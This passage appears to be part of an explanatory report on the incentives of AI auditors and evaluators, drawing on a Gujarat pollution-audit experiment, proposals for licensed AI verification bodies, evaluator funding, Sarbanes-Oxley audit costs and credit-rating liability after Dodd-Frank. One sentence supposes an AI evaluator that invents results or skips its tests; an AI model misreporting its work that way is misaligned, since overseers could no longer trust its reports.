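- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

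The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of those plants without warning, to compare auditors' reports with actual conditions under both systems.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
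| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under ordinary audits, 59% of the back-check readings for airborne particles were over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. The reform removed most of the false reporting, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some remained.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer compliant readings at the plants in the reformed group. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the result. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others had earlier argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. In Gujarat, changing the incentives overcame much of whatever bias of that kind existed.

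Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the regulator was likely to act only on extreme readings. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly above it.

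The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution at those plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still write a false report if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not randomly assigned. In the leniency condition, the package cut R to almost nothing and raised d.

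An AI regulator could copy random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but back-checks would be harder. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney for the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could rerun the first one's tests on the same version of a model. This would catch an evaluator that invented results or skipped the work, but it would not show whether the tests were the right ones. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it probably does with an AI developer.

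### The dispute over a market for AI verification

Several American proposals would create a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The government would set safety outcomes, and the IVOs would compete to certify developers that meet them. In the version that the nonprofit Fathom promotes, developers would choose whether to take part, and those that earn a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits.

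In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl argued that such a market would favour speed and low cost over safety. Scholl mainly compares it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to be lenient would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. In terms of the leniency condition, R was large, while L was small and came late.

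Scholl adds that an AI developer's customers may not push for strictness either. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because the buyer's own property would burn. Some buyers of AI might find a lightly checked product more useful, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A verifier would also have few ways to put pressure on a developer. An earlier scheme by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic would have let private regulators impose real penalties on developers. Scholl objects that under Fathom's version, a verifier's only serious threat is to drop the client and lose the income.

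Supporters mostly compare IVOs with what exists now. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) note that the public learned about several AI hacking incidents that summer only because the companies involved disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. Fathom, where Andrew Freedman is chief executive, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the model combines public accountability with private technical skill, because government would set the standards and expert bodies would do the testing. Supporters also expect competition to keep verifiers' methods up to date, which a slow-moving agency would struggle to do.

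The threat of losing a licence is the strongest part of the supporters' answer. A verifier that lost its licence would lose its income from every client, so the threat works even on a firm that could never pay a large fine. But the potential loss must be large enough and the threat credible. In the example, the auditor approves everything until it has more than $105 million at risk in fines and lost business combined. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and a government with only a handful of licensed verifiers would have the same worry.

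Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for an easy verifier, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. The Gujarat results suggest this is too pessimistic. Auditors there could not compete for clients but did compete for the accuracy bonus, and reporting seems to have improved when the bonus began. AI verifiers could compete in the same way if somebody could measure their accuracy. That would be difficult, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the evaluation field as still young.

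A lenient verifier could leave the public worse off than no verifier at all if its certificate protects the developer in court. The developer with $400 million in assets has at least that much to lose from an accident, and an easily obtained certificate would remove some of its incentive to prevent one. If the certificate only provides information, a lenient verifier may do little harm and may still find problems that a developer would have kept quiet.

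AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern as Scholl about verifiers whom developers select and pay, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer pays the claims out of its own capital, so its d × L is much larger than an auditor's. The insurer would still need to see how careful the developer is, and it could not cover a harm larger than its own assets.

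### Who pays AI evaluators now

Nobody has settled how AI evaluators should be paid. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, most of them nonprofits, that large AI companies suddenly wanted to work with after several safety incidents. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

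Some evaluators refuse payment from developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can act dangerously on their own, takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It accepts free access to models and free use of them from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all of its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

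That last promise sets f to zero but does not change R, because an evaluator that gets the same fee for good and bad news may still expect fewer contracts after bad news. An unpaid evaluator also depends on the developer, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says she has heard evaluators say that they have to be careful because they want the company to let them back in. The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. OpenAI's 2025 terms required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from the work, which OpenAI said was to check confidentiality and factual accuracy.

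In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to have staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess it from the inside. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because readers can discount a report if they know what the evaluator could not see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting only six weeks.

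These arrangements are voluntary and short, so the evaluators soon need the company's agreement again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they did not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund as a remedy. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

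If developers paid into a fund but still decided which evaluators to admit, evaluators would have almost as much reason to please them as before. A fund would also leave other conflicts of interest in place. Koivula and Tlaie mention evaluators who used to work for AI companies and still own shares in them, and evaluators who hope to be hired by a company they are assessing. The plan includes rotating assessors after a set period, but it has no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks.

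### The cost of independence

The obvious remedy for this leniency is to forbid the auditor any stake in the developer, including shares, side contracts and the hope of being hired again. This would also remove the auditor's share in the benefits of a release, and auditors refuse too much when they lack that share.

The effect of an independence rule therefore depends on how large a penalty the auditor expects. The table shows the highest accident risk the auditor would approve for the same release, which is worth $100 million and could cause a $1 billion accident. The right limit is 10%.

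| What the auditor gains by approving | Expected penalty after an accident: $10 million | Expected penalty after an accident: $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $21 million (fee and future work) | Approves any risk | 2.1% |
| $1 million (fee only) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Nothing (flat fee, no future work) | Refuses any risk | Refuses any risk |

When the expected penalty is $10 million, an auditor that would have approved everything applies the right risk limit once a rule bans repeat work for the developer. When the expected penalty is $1 billion, the auditor is already overcautious, and the same rule makes it twenty-one times stricter. If the rule also removes the last $1 million the auditor gains by approving a release, the auditor refuses every release that carries any risk, even under the smaller penalty. Legislators could easily end up with a bad combination if they set independence rules and penalties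 separately.

The auditor has the same limit as society when its gain from approving, as a share of the release's total value, equals its expected penalty as a share of the harm, or (f + R)/B = dL/H. In the first example the auditor gains the equivalent of 21% of the benefits and expects to bear 1% of the harm, so it is too lenient. An auditor that gains 1% of the benefits and expects to bear all of the harm is too cautious.

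An auditor is more likely to be too lenient than too cautious when the developer chooses it and can easily replace it, when a few clients provide most of its income, and when accidents happen long after the audit, are hard to trace or cause harm far greater than the auditor's assets. These conditions describe small AI evaluators fairly well. Over-caution is more likely when someone else assigns the auditor, the fee is flat, and the auditor is rich enough to expect to pay for most of any harm.

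The auditing scheme in Gujarat avoided the trade-off. Its auditors had no stake in whether a factory passed, but they did not become too strict, because they earned a bonus for accurate readings and did not have to pay for the pollution itself. A similar scheme for AI would have to penalise unjustified refusals as well as unjustified approvals. Unjustified refusals are hard to identify, because a model that is never released has no record of use to show that it was safe.

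The same auditor can be too strict about a small accident and too lenient about a catastrophe. Suppose it gains $2 million by approving a release worth $100 million. If the release might cause a $20 million accident, and investigators would certainly trace it to the auditor and make it pay in full, the auditor refuses at any risk above 10%, even though the release would be worthwhile if the accident were certain. If the release might instead cause a $1 billion catastrophe, for which the auditor would have a one-in-five chance of paying $50 million, it approves at risks of up to 20%, twice the 10% at which the expected damage equals the release's value.

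## Unclear duties and misjudged compliance costs

An auditor can avoid liability for negligence fairly easily if it knows what care the law requires. But laws often require only "reasonable" care, and a court decides what was reasonable after something has gone wrong. The auditor therefore has to guess how much testing will be enough, and may do far too much or far too little.

AI auditors have little guidance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable ("frontier") systems. Level one matches the best current practice. Level two, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the developer's own statements. Levels three and four are not yet feasible. An auditor that works to level one today cannot be sure that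 a court won't later expect level two. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher also notes that the concepts of AI auditing lack settled definitions.

The amount of work can vary widely even when the auditor's task is narrow. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety policy. In the lightest version, the reviewer reads public documents and organisation charts. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also interviews staff and examines monitoring systems and code.

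### Why uncertainty pushes both ways

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985). One of its examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters. If it knows the legal standard, and the standard matches the level of care that is best for society, it takes exactly that much care. If it took less, it would have to pay for the fires, and taking more would cost money without reducing its liability.

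Uncertainty about the standard of care has two opposite effects on how much care a railway takes. A careless railway may escape liability because the court happens to apply a lax standard, so it has less reason to prevent fires. But each extra precaution makes the court less likely to find the railway negligent, and a railway that isn't found negligent pays nothing, even for fires that proper care would not have prevented. This gives it a reason to take more care than it should.

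Start from the level of care that is best for society. Let q be the chance that the railway is liable at that level, and D the damages it would then expect to pay. One more precaution would prevent an amount of harm h and lower the chance of liability by r. The railway takes too much care if

r × D > (1 – q) × h

and too little if the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side is what the railway gains from a better chance of escaping the bill. The right-hand side is the part of the prevented harm that it ignores because it might not have had to pay anyway.

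Suppose q is 40%, D is $10 million and h is $1 million. If the precaution lowers the chance of liability by ten percentage points, the left-hand side is $1 million and the right-hand side is $0.6 million, so the railway over-complies. The precaution is worth $1.4 million to the railway but prevents only $1 million of harm. If it lowers the chance by five points, it is worth $0.9 million to the railway, so the railway under-complies.

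In the case Calfee and Craswell work through, parties usually over-comply even though courts are as likely to demand too little care as too much. The exception is when the right level of risk is close to zero, because a party that has taken proper care then has little expected harm left to pay for. This exception could matter for AI catastrophes, where the right level of risk may be very low. Risk aversion makes over-compliance more likely, since a risk-averse firm will pay extra to avoid a lawsuit.

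Calfee and Craswell also find that the usual advice to set damages by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment is right if a negligent party pays only for the additional harm that its negligence caused. If it has to pay for all of the harm, the multiplier on damages should be smaller, and sometimes below one.

*Probabilistic Compliance* takes another approach, which gives a less ambiguous prediction. It concludes that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. On that view, vague duties would be more likely to make AI auditors lax than overcautious. Clearer rules help under both approaches, but the approaches differ on which error the rules would correct.

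### An auditor that tests for twelve weeks

Calfee and Craswell assume that a party pays for its own precautions, but much of the cost of a longer audit falls on the developer, whose release has to wait.

Suppose the law requires an auditor to test a model for a "reasonable" time, which is equally likely to be any length from 4 to 12 weeks. There is a 10% chance that a court or regulator examines whether the auditor tested for long enough, and if it didn't, it owes $10 million. Each week of testing costs the auditor $50,000 and costs the developer $1 million in delay. Each of the first six weeks prevents $3 million of expected harm, and each later week prevents $200,000.

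| Weeks of testing | Chance that the testing falls short | Auditor's spending on testing | Auditor's expected penalty | Auditor's total cost | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | 100% | $0.2 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $7.8 million |
| 6 | 75% | $0.3 million | $0.75 million | $1.05 million | $11.7 million |
| 8 | 50% | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $10 million |
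| 12 | 0% | $0.6 million | $0 | $0.6 million | $6.6 million |

Six weeks of testing is best for society, because each later week costs $1.05 million and prevents only $200,000 of harm. But each week after the fourth costs the auditor $50,000 and lowers its expected penalty by $125,000, so it tests for all twelve weeks. The last six weeks produce a net loss to society of $5.1 million.

Now suppose the auditor also had to pay for the delay. One week of testing would cost it $1.05 million, more than the $1 million it expects to lose by not testing. It would therefore do no testing, and society would lose the $11.7 million benefit of the first six weeks. The same vague rule and the same penalty can lead to twelve weeks of testing or to none, depending on who pays for the delay.

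No fixed penalty leads the original auditor to stop testing at six weeks. Twelve weeks of testing costs it $600,000, so it tests for twelve weeks if the penalty is above $6 million and not at all if the penalty is below that.

A clear rule works much better. If the regulator announces that six weeks of testing is enough, the auditor spends $300,000 to avoid an expected penalty of $1 million and then stops. The regulator does not have to remove all the uncertainty. This auditor tests up to the strictest standard a court might apply, so it would also stop at six weeks if the law ruled out any longer requirement but left the minimum vague. Clarity would not help with the auditor that pays for the delay, because it would not do six weeks of testing unless the penalty exceeded $63 million.

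Another solution is to make the penalty depend on the size of the shortfall. Suppose the auditor owes damages only for the harm that the missing weeks of testing would have prevented, and the chance of an examination is still 10%. Each additional week of testing then saves the auditor at least $225,000 in expected damages through the sixth week, and at most $15,000 after that. The auditor therefore stops at six weeks, even though the required time is still unclear.

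However, the court would need to know what the auditor would have found in the missing weeks. The result also depends on the size of the damages. If the law multiplied them by ten, to make up for the 10% chance of an examination, the auditor would test for ten weeks. With the same tenfold damages, an auditor that also paid for the delay would stop at six weeks. The usual multiplier assumes that a party pays the full cost of its precautions, so it can lead to over-testing when somebody else pays most of that cost.

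Vague standards might also lead developers to buy more audits than they need. California's SB 813, a 2026 bill to register independent verification organizations, provided that an audit to an "identified" standard would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI. In a letter opposing the bill, the software industry group BSA (2026) objected that nobody could tell which standards counted as identified, or how a court would decide whether one applied. BSA argued that developers would buy audits defensively even though the bill made them voluntary. It wanted a provision that going without an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

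That prediction comes from a group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and is not evidence of what developers have done. Companies may also have other reasons to want clear rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) argues that more legal uncertainty harms firms when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement.

### How each party can misjudge the cost

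The regulator in the example can choose the right testing time only because it knows that a week of delay costs $1 million. If it believes the cost is $100,000, each of the last six weeks seems to cost $150,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm, so it requires twelve weeks. This mistake costs society $5.1 million. If it believes the cost is $3 million, even the first week seems to cost more than it is worth, so it requires no testing and society loses $11.7 million.

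A developer that has never been through such an audit may misjudge its cost. If it underestimates the cost, it may commit to a release date it cannot meet, and if it overestimates the cost, it may abandon a worthwhile model. A developer with a good estimate may also give the regulator a higher one in the hope of a weaker rule.

The auditor knows its own costs but has little reason to find out what the delay costs the developer. In the example, it would test for twelve weeks regardless of whether a week of delay cost the developer $1 million or $10 million. A regulator that asks auditors about the full cost of a rule will therefore mostly learn about fees and staff time.

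### The costs of Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, provides a well-documented case of misjudged audit costs. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess the controls that keep its financial reports accurate, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

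The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, first estimated that the work would take five extra hours per filing, according to the magazine CFO. A lawyer at Intel replied that the estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), the SEC raised its estimate to 383 hours a year per company. The SEC (2003) put the total cost at $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, but warned that many companies would spend more than the average in the first year.

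Companies also underestimated the cost. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed its members before and after they first had to comply. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the average first-year figures.

| | Expected in January 2004 | Expected in July 2004 | Reported in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work | $0.61 million | $1.28 million | $1.34 million |
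| Other outside costs | $0.73 million | $1.04 million | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's attestation | $0.59 million | $0.82 million | $1.30 million |
| Total | $1.94 million | $3.14 million | $4.36 million |

By July 2004 the companies' estimate of their own internal work was within 5% of the final figure. They mainly underestimated what other firms would charge. Auditors' fees were 58% above the July estimate, and spending on consultants and software was 66% above it, according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, since it knows its own staff much better than it knows how much work an auditor will consider necessary.

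It is unfair to compare the $4.36 million with the SEC's $91,000, as critics often do, and conclude that the regulator was wrong by a factor of almost fifty. The 217 companies in the survey had average revenues of $5 billion, while the SEC's figure was an average for companies of all sizes. Lee also explains in *About That $91,000* that the SEC was estimating only the paperwork under section 404(a). The estimate left out the auditor's attestation, software, travel and the cost of maintaining the controls, which a 1977 law already required.

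A fairer comparison is with companies that had to comply only with section 404(a). Economists at the SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives and found that, before a set of reforms in 2007, these companies' median cost was $111,000 and their mean cost was $425,000. The SEC's forecast was close to the median but less than a quarter of the mean. For some small companies, the forecast was too high. The magazine CFO reported on a consultancy's study of 29 small companies, which had spent $53,724 on average.

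### Did the auditors test too much?

High costs do not prove over-compliance, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, found some when it reviewed the first year of section 404 audits. Some auditors had tested everything in much the same way and put more effort than necessary into low-risk areas. PCAOB (2005) said that this approach had also made some audits less effective. An auditor can therefore do too much work overall and still neglect the areas where problems are most likely.

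In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original rules, Auditing Standard No. 2, with Auditing Standard No. 5. In its release on the new standard, it acknowledged that costs had been higher than expected and that auditors had at times seemed to do more than an effective audit needed. The new standard had far fewer mandatory steps, and the SEC (2007) said auditors could now concentrate on the tests they judged necessary.

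Among companies subject to both parts of section 404, the mean total cost of compliance fell from $2.87 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million after them, according to the SEC's economists. The part of the audit fee that companies attributed to section 404 audits fell by 21%, from $821,000 to $652,000. The reforms changed the audit standard and also gave managers new guidance, so the standard may not explain the whole decline.

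The reforms probably reduced costs, but costs would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because companies and auditors were gaining experience. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) reports that average costs continued to fall, to $1.7 million in 2007, though different companies answered each year. The SEC's economists partly separated the effect of the reforms from that of experience by comparing companies at the same stage of compliance. Companies in their second year of compliance with section 404(b) had significantly lower costs after the reforms than before. For companies complying for the first time, the fall in mean total cost was not statistically significant.

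It is also unclear why the auditors had tested so much. Fear of liability is one possible explanation, but the original standard also required many steps, and auditors could charge their clients for the additional hours. The auditor in the twelve-week example loses $50,000 on each week of testing, whereas an auditor that profits from each week has a reason to keep testing even if it doesn't fear being sued.

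It is also unclear whether the early audits cost more than they were worth. The PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals* credits the earlier regime with helping companies find and correct thousands of undetected weaknesses. In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48% said it had improved the company's ability to prevent and detect fraud. Most of those who compared costs with benefits still thought the costs were larger. However, the companies paid the costs, while many of the benefits went to investors. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of financial reports, who generally found the new disclosures useful.

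The cost of these audits is still hard to measure more than two decades after the law passed. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, estimates that a company's total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption from section 404(b). The sample was small and may not represent other companies. Auditors generally do not itemise this work on their bills, and companies use the same staff and software for other purposes. A regulator that wanted good figures for AI audits would need to require auditors to bill for them separately from the start.

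### Do regulators usually underestimate costs?

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, most of them US environmental and workplace safety regulations, with later studies of the same rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of only 3, so the underestimate for Section 404 may not be typical.

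The imbalance is less significant than it looks, because regulators often also overestimated how much a rule would accomplish, for example when some firms did not comply. If half of the factories ignore a rule, it costs about half as much as expected, but it also prevents less pollution. For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were about as likely to be too low as too high.

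The results also depend on which rules a researcher can find. In an earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) examined 25 rules and found 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within its stated range or within 25% of its central estimate. Few rules had a detailed follow-up study, because agencies had no duty to commission one and could be embarrassed by the result.

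Regulators did consistently overestimate unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let firms look for the cheapest way to comply, and they often found cheaper methods than predicted. Before the US introduced permits for sulphur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost of reducing emissions reached $1,500 a ton. In the late 1990s the permits sold for about $150 a ton. AI testing could become cheaper in a similar way if evaluators automate it, but a rule that prescribed every test would give them less opportunity to automate.

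Complaints can also bias a forecast upwards. Companies object when a regulator's estimate is too low, as Intel did, but have little reason to object when it is too high. Harrington and colleagues judged only the agencies' own forecasts, partly because companies may strategically exaggerate their costs.

Section 404 and the environmental rules therefore give regulators no simple correction to apply to AI. Both cases also mostly concern direct spending on compliance. Harrington and colleagues note that official forecasts only sometimes include the cost of waiting, and usually leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation. Those are the costs that matter most when an auditor delays or refuses a good release. In the twelve-week example, delay accounts for 95% of each week's cost, so even a perfect forecast of audit fees would miss nearly all of it.

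### What AI rules and audits might cost

In its 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost the supplier of a typical €170,000 high-risk system about €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models only later, so these figures are of little use for estimating the cost of regulating a frontier developer. They are also forecasts rather than records of what companies have spent.

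US state laws on frontier AI are too new for a study like that of Harrington and colleagues, which would need reliable figures for costs after the laws took effect. A researcher would also have to work out how much developers would have spent on safety anyway, since large developers already had safety teams and published policies before these laws existed. The same question complicated the SEC's estimate, because companies already had a duty to maintain financial controls.

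Direct evidence on the cost of frontier audits is also scarce. Koivula and Tlaie give figures for their proposed assessment fund, but they based them on companies' capital spending, not on the price of an audit. Experience with section 404 doesn't help much either, because a financial auditor examines the same kinds of records at every company, while an AI evaluator may have to invent new tests for each model.

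Homewood and colleagues explain what would affect the cost of a review. Reviewers' fees rise with the time they spend, and a review takes longer if the relevant information is scattered across several teams. The developer's senior managers have to negotiate the terms, staff have to give interviews, and lawyers may have to check which documents the reviewer can see. Some of these costs don't depend on the developer's size, so they could be too high for a small company. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with the reviewer and involve their lawyers early.

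Nobody has measured whether unclear duties make AI evaluators test for longer or turn down more work. To find out, researchers would need to know how long evaluators tested similar models under clear and unclear rules, what the additional tests found, and how long the testing delayed each release. Developers have the best information about delays, but they often postpone releases for commercial reasons, and those that dislike the rules have an incentive to blame the evaluator.

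## Evidence from financial auditors and credit-rating agencies

AI auditors have almost no track record, but financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have done similar work for about a century. An auditor vouches for a company's accounts. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA (safest) to D (in default). Both usually charge the company they assess and influence it mainly through what they are willing to certify.

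The best-studied change in credit-rating agencies' liability came in July 2010, when the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. Over two years of the crisis, the agencies had downgraded 90% of the collateralised debt obligations (securities built from mortgages and other debts) issued with AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007. Congress wanted to make the agencies liable for such mistakes.

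### The agencies' refusal in July 2010

One part of the Act, concerning asset-backed securities, had an effect within hours. These securities are bonds that pay investors out of a pool of loans, such as car loans. If the sale of such a bond depended on a rating, SEC rules required the seller to disclose the rating in its offering documents. The agencies were exempt from liability for ratings disclosed there.

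Section 939G of the Act abolished the exemption. A seller that wanted to print a rating in an offering document now needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert, and an agency that consented could be liable for material misstatements under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that Fitch, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and DBRS all refused to consent until they understood the new liability, but said they would go on publishing ratings. Fitch argued that ratings are predictions, which nobody can verify as facts.

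Sellers could not sell the bonds without disclosing the ratings, and could not disclose the ratings without the rating agencies' consent. On the day the president signed the Act, Scott (2010), in *Big three rating agencies prohibit use of their bond ratings*, reported that parts of the bond market had been shutting down that week. Ford's finance company had to postpone a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, and *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* (Asset Securitization Report, 2010) mentions a second seller that reportedly pulled out.

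Ford wrote to the SEC on 22 July, and SEC staff replied the same day that for six months they would not recommend enforcement action against sellers that left the ratings out. Ford then went ahead with its offering. In November the agencies were still refusing to let sellers include their ratings, so the SEC (2010) extended the relief "pending further notice". It acknowledged that without the relief nobody could make a registered offering of these securities.

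The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just made. More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories were still asking the SEC to reverse the exemption.

The freeze did little measurable damage. It lasted only days, and in *SEC Moves to Block New Asset-Backed Securities Issuance ‘Flash-Freeze’*, Golobay (2010) quotes an SEC official who said that few issuers were using the registered market at the time. How much damage a year-long refusal would have done is unknown.

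The refusal is still good evidence for Hamdani's argument about intermediaries that have little to gain from agreeing. The agencies earned their fees by rating bonds, and consenting to be named brought them little extra. Fitch published a report on the Ford deal. In the notation used earlier, f was close to zero for the decision to consent, so even a small expected sanction was enough to make the agencies refuse. Sellers could not switch to a more willing agency because all the main ones had refused together.

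A law that required a certificate for every AI release and made certifiers heavily liable could produce the same standoff. The government would then have to choose between halting releases and suspending its own rule, a choice the SEC made within a day.

### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Other parts of the Act did apply to the agencies. Before the Act, investors suing over a bad rating had to show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Afterwards, they only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The Act also let the SEC bar an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

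A credit-rating agency can expect lawsuits if it rates a company highly just before the company defaults, but investors and regulators are unlikely to challenge a low rating of a company that survives. Higher liability might therefore lead agencies to investigate more carefully, or simply to lower their ratings.

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) tested these two possibilities on 26,625 rating announcements for bonds of non-financial US companies. They compared about 18,600 announcements made between January 2006 and the signing of the Act with about 8,000 made between then and May 2012, adjusting for each company's debts, profits, share-price volatility and similar characteristics.

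They also compared industries. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond, but the market share of their smaller rival, Fitch, varies by industry. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guard their reputations more carefully where Fitch is weak, because they have more future profit to protect there. If self-protection explains the lower ratings, ratings should have fallen most in those industries.

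| Change after the Act | All industries | Quarter of industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |

A false warning here is a rating below investment grade on a bond that does not default within a year. The increase for all industries is equivalent to about 14 percentage points. Share prices also reacted about half as much to downgrades as before, though that result was statistically weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

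Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, and that investors then learned less from each downgrade. The approval examples did not include this harm from over-caution. An auditor that refuses nearly every release blocks good ones, and people can no longer learn from its refusals which releases are bad.

The unadjusted figures moved the other way. The average rating improved by almost one grade after the Act, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%. Companies were recovering from the recession, so their ratings should have improved. The finding is that ratings improved less than the companies' finances would have predicted, so it depends on having adjusted for the recovery correctly. Adding controls for the business cycle did not change the results. The effect was also stronger when the "after" period began in December 2009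 than when it began in July 2009, when a first version of the bill appeared, and stronger still when it began at the signing.

The definition of a false warning is a bigger problem. Few companies default in any one year, even among those with poor ratings. If an agency correctly judged that each of 100 companies had a 5% chance of defaulting, about 95 would not default, and the measure would count their ratings as false warnings. In practice it counts almost every rating below investment grade, so it provides little independent evidence that those ratings were too low. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is stringent, and report similar results when they allow two years for a default.

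The study also could not test whether the Act reduced missed defaults, the benefit Congress had in mind, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating.

### Was it the law or the crisis?

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, agrees that markets relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis but disputes the reason. deHaan compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with ratings during the crisis and from mid-2009 to 2013. The main tests covered every outstanding rating, because an agency that leaves a rating alone is implicitly repeating it.

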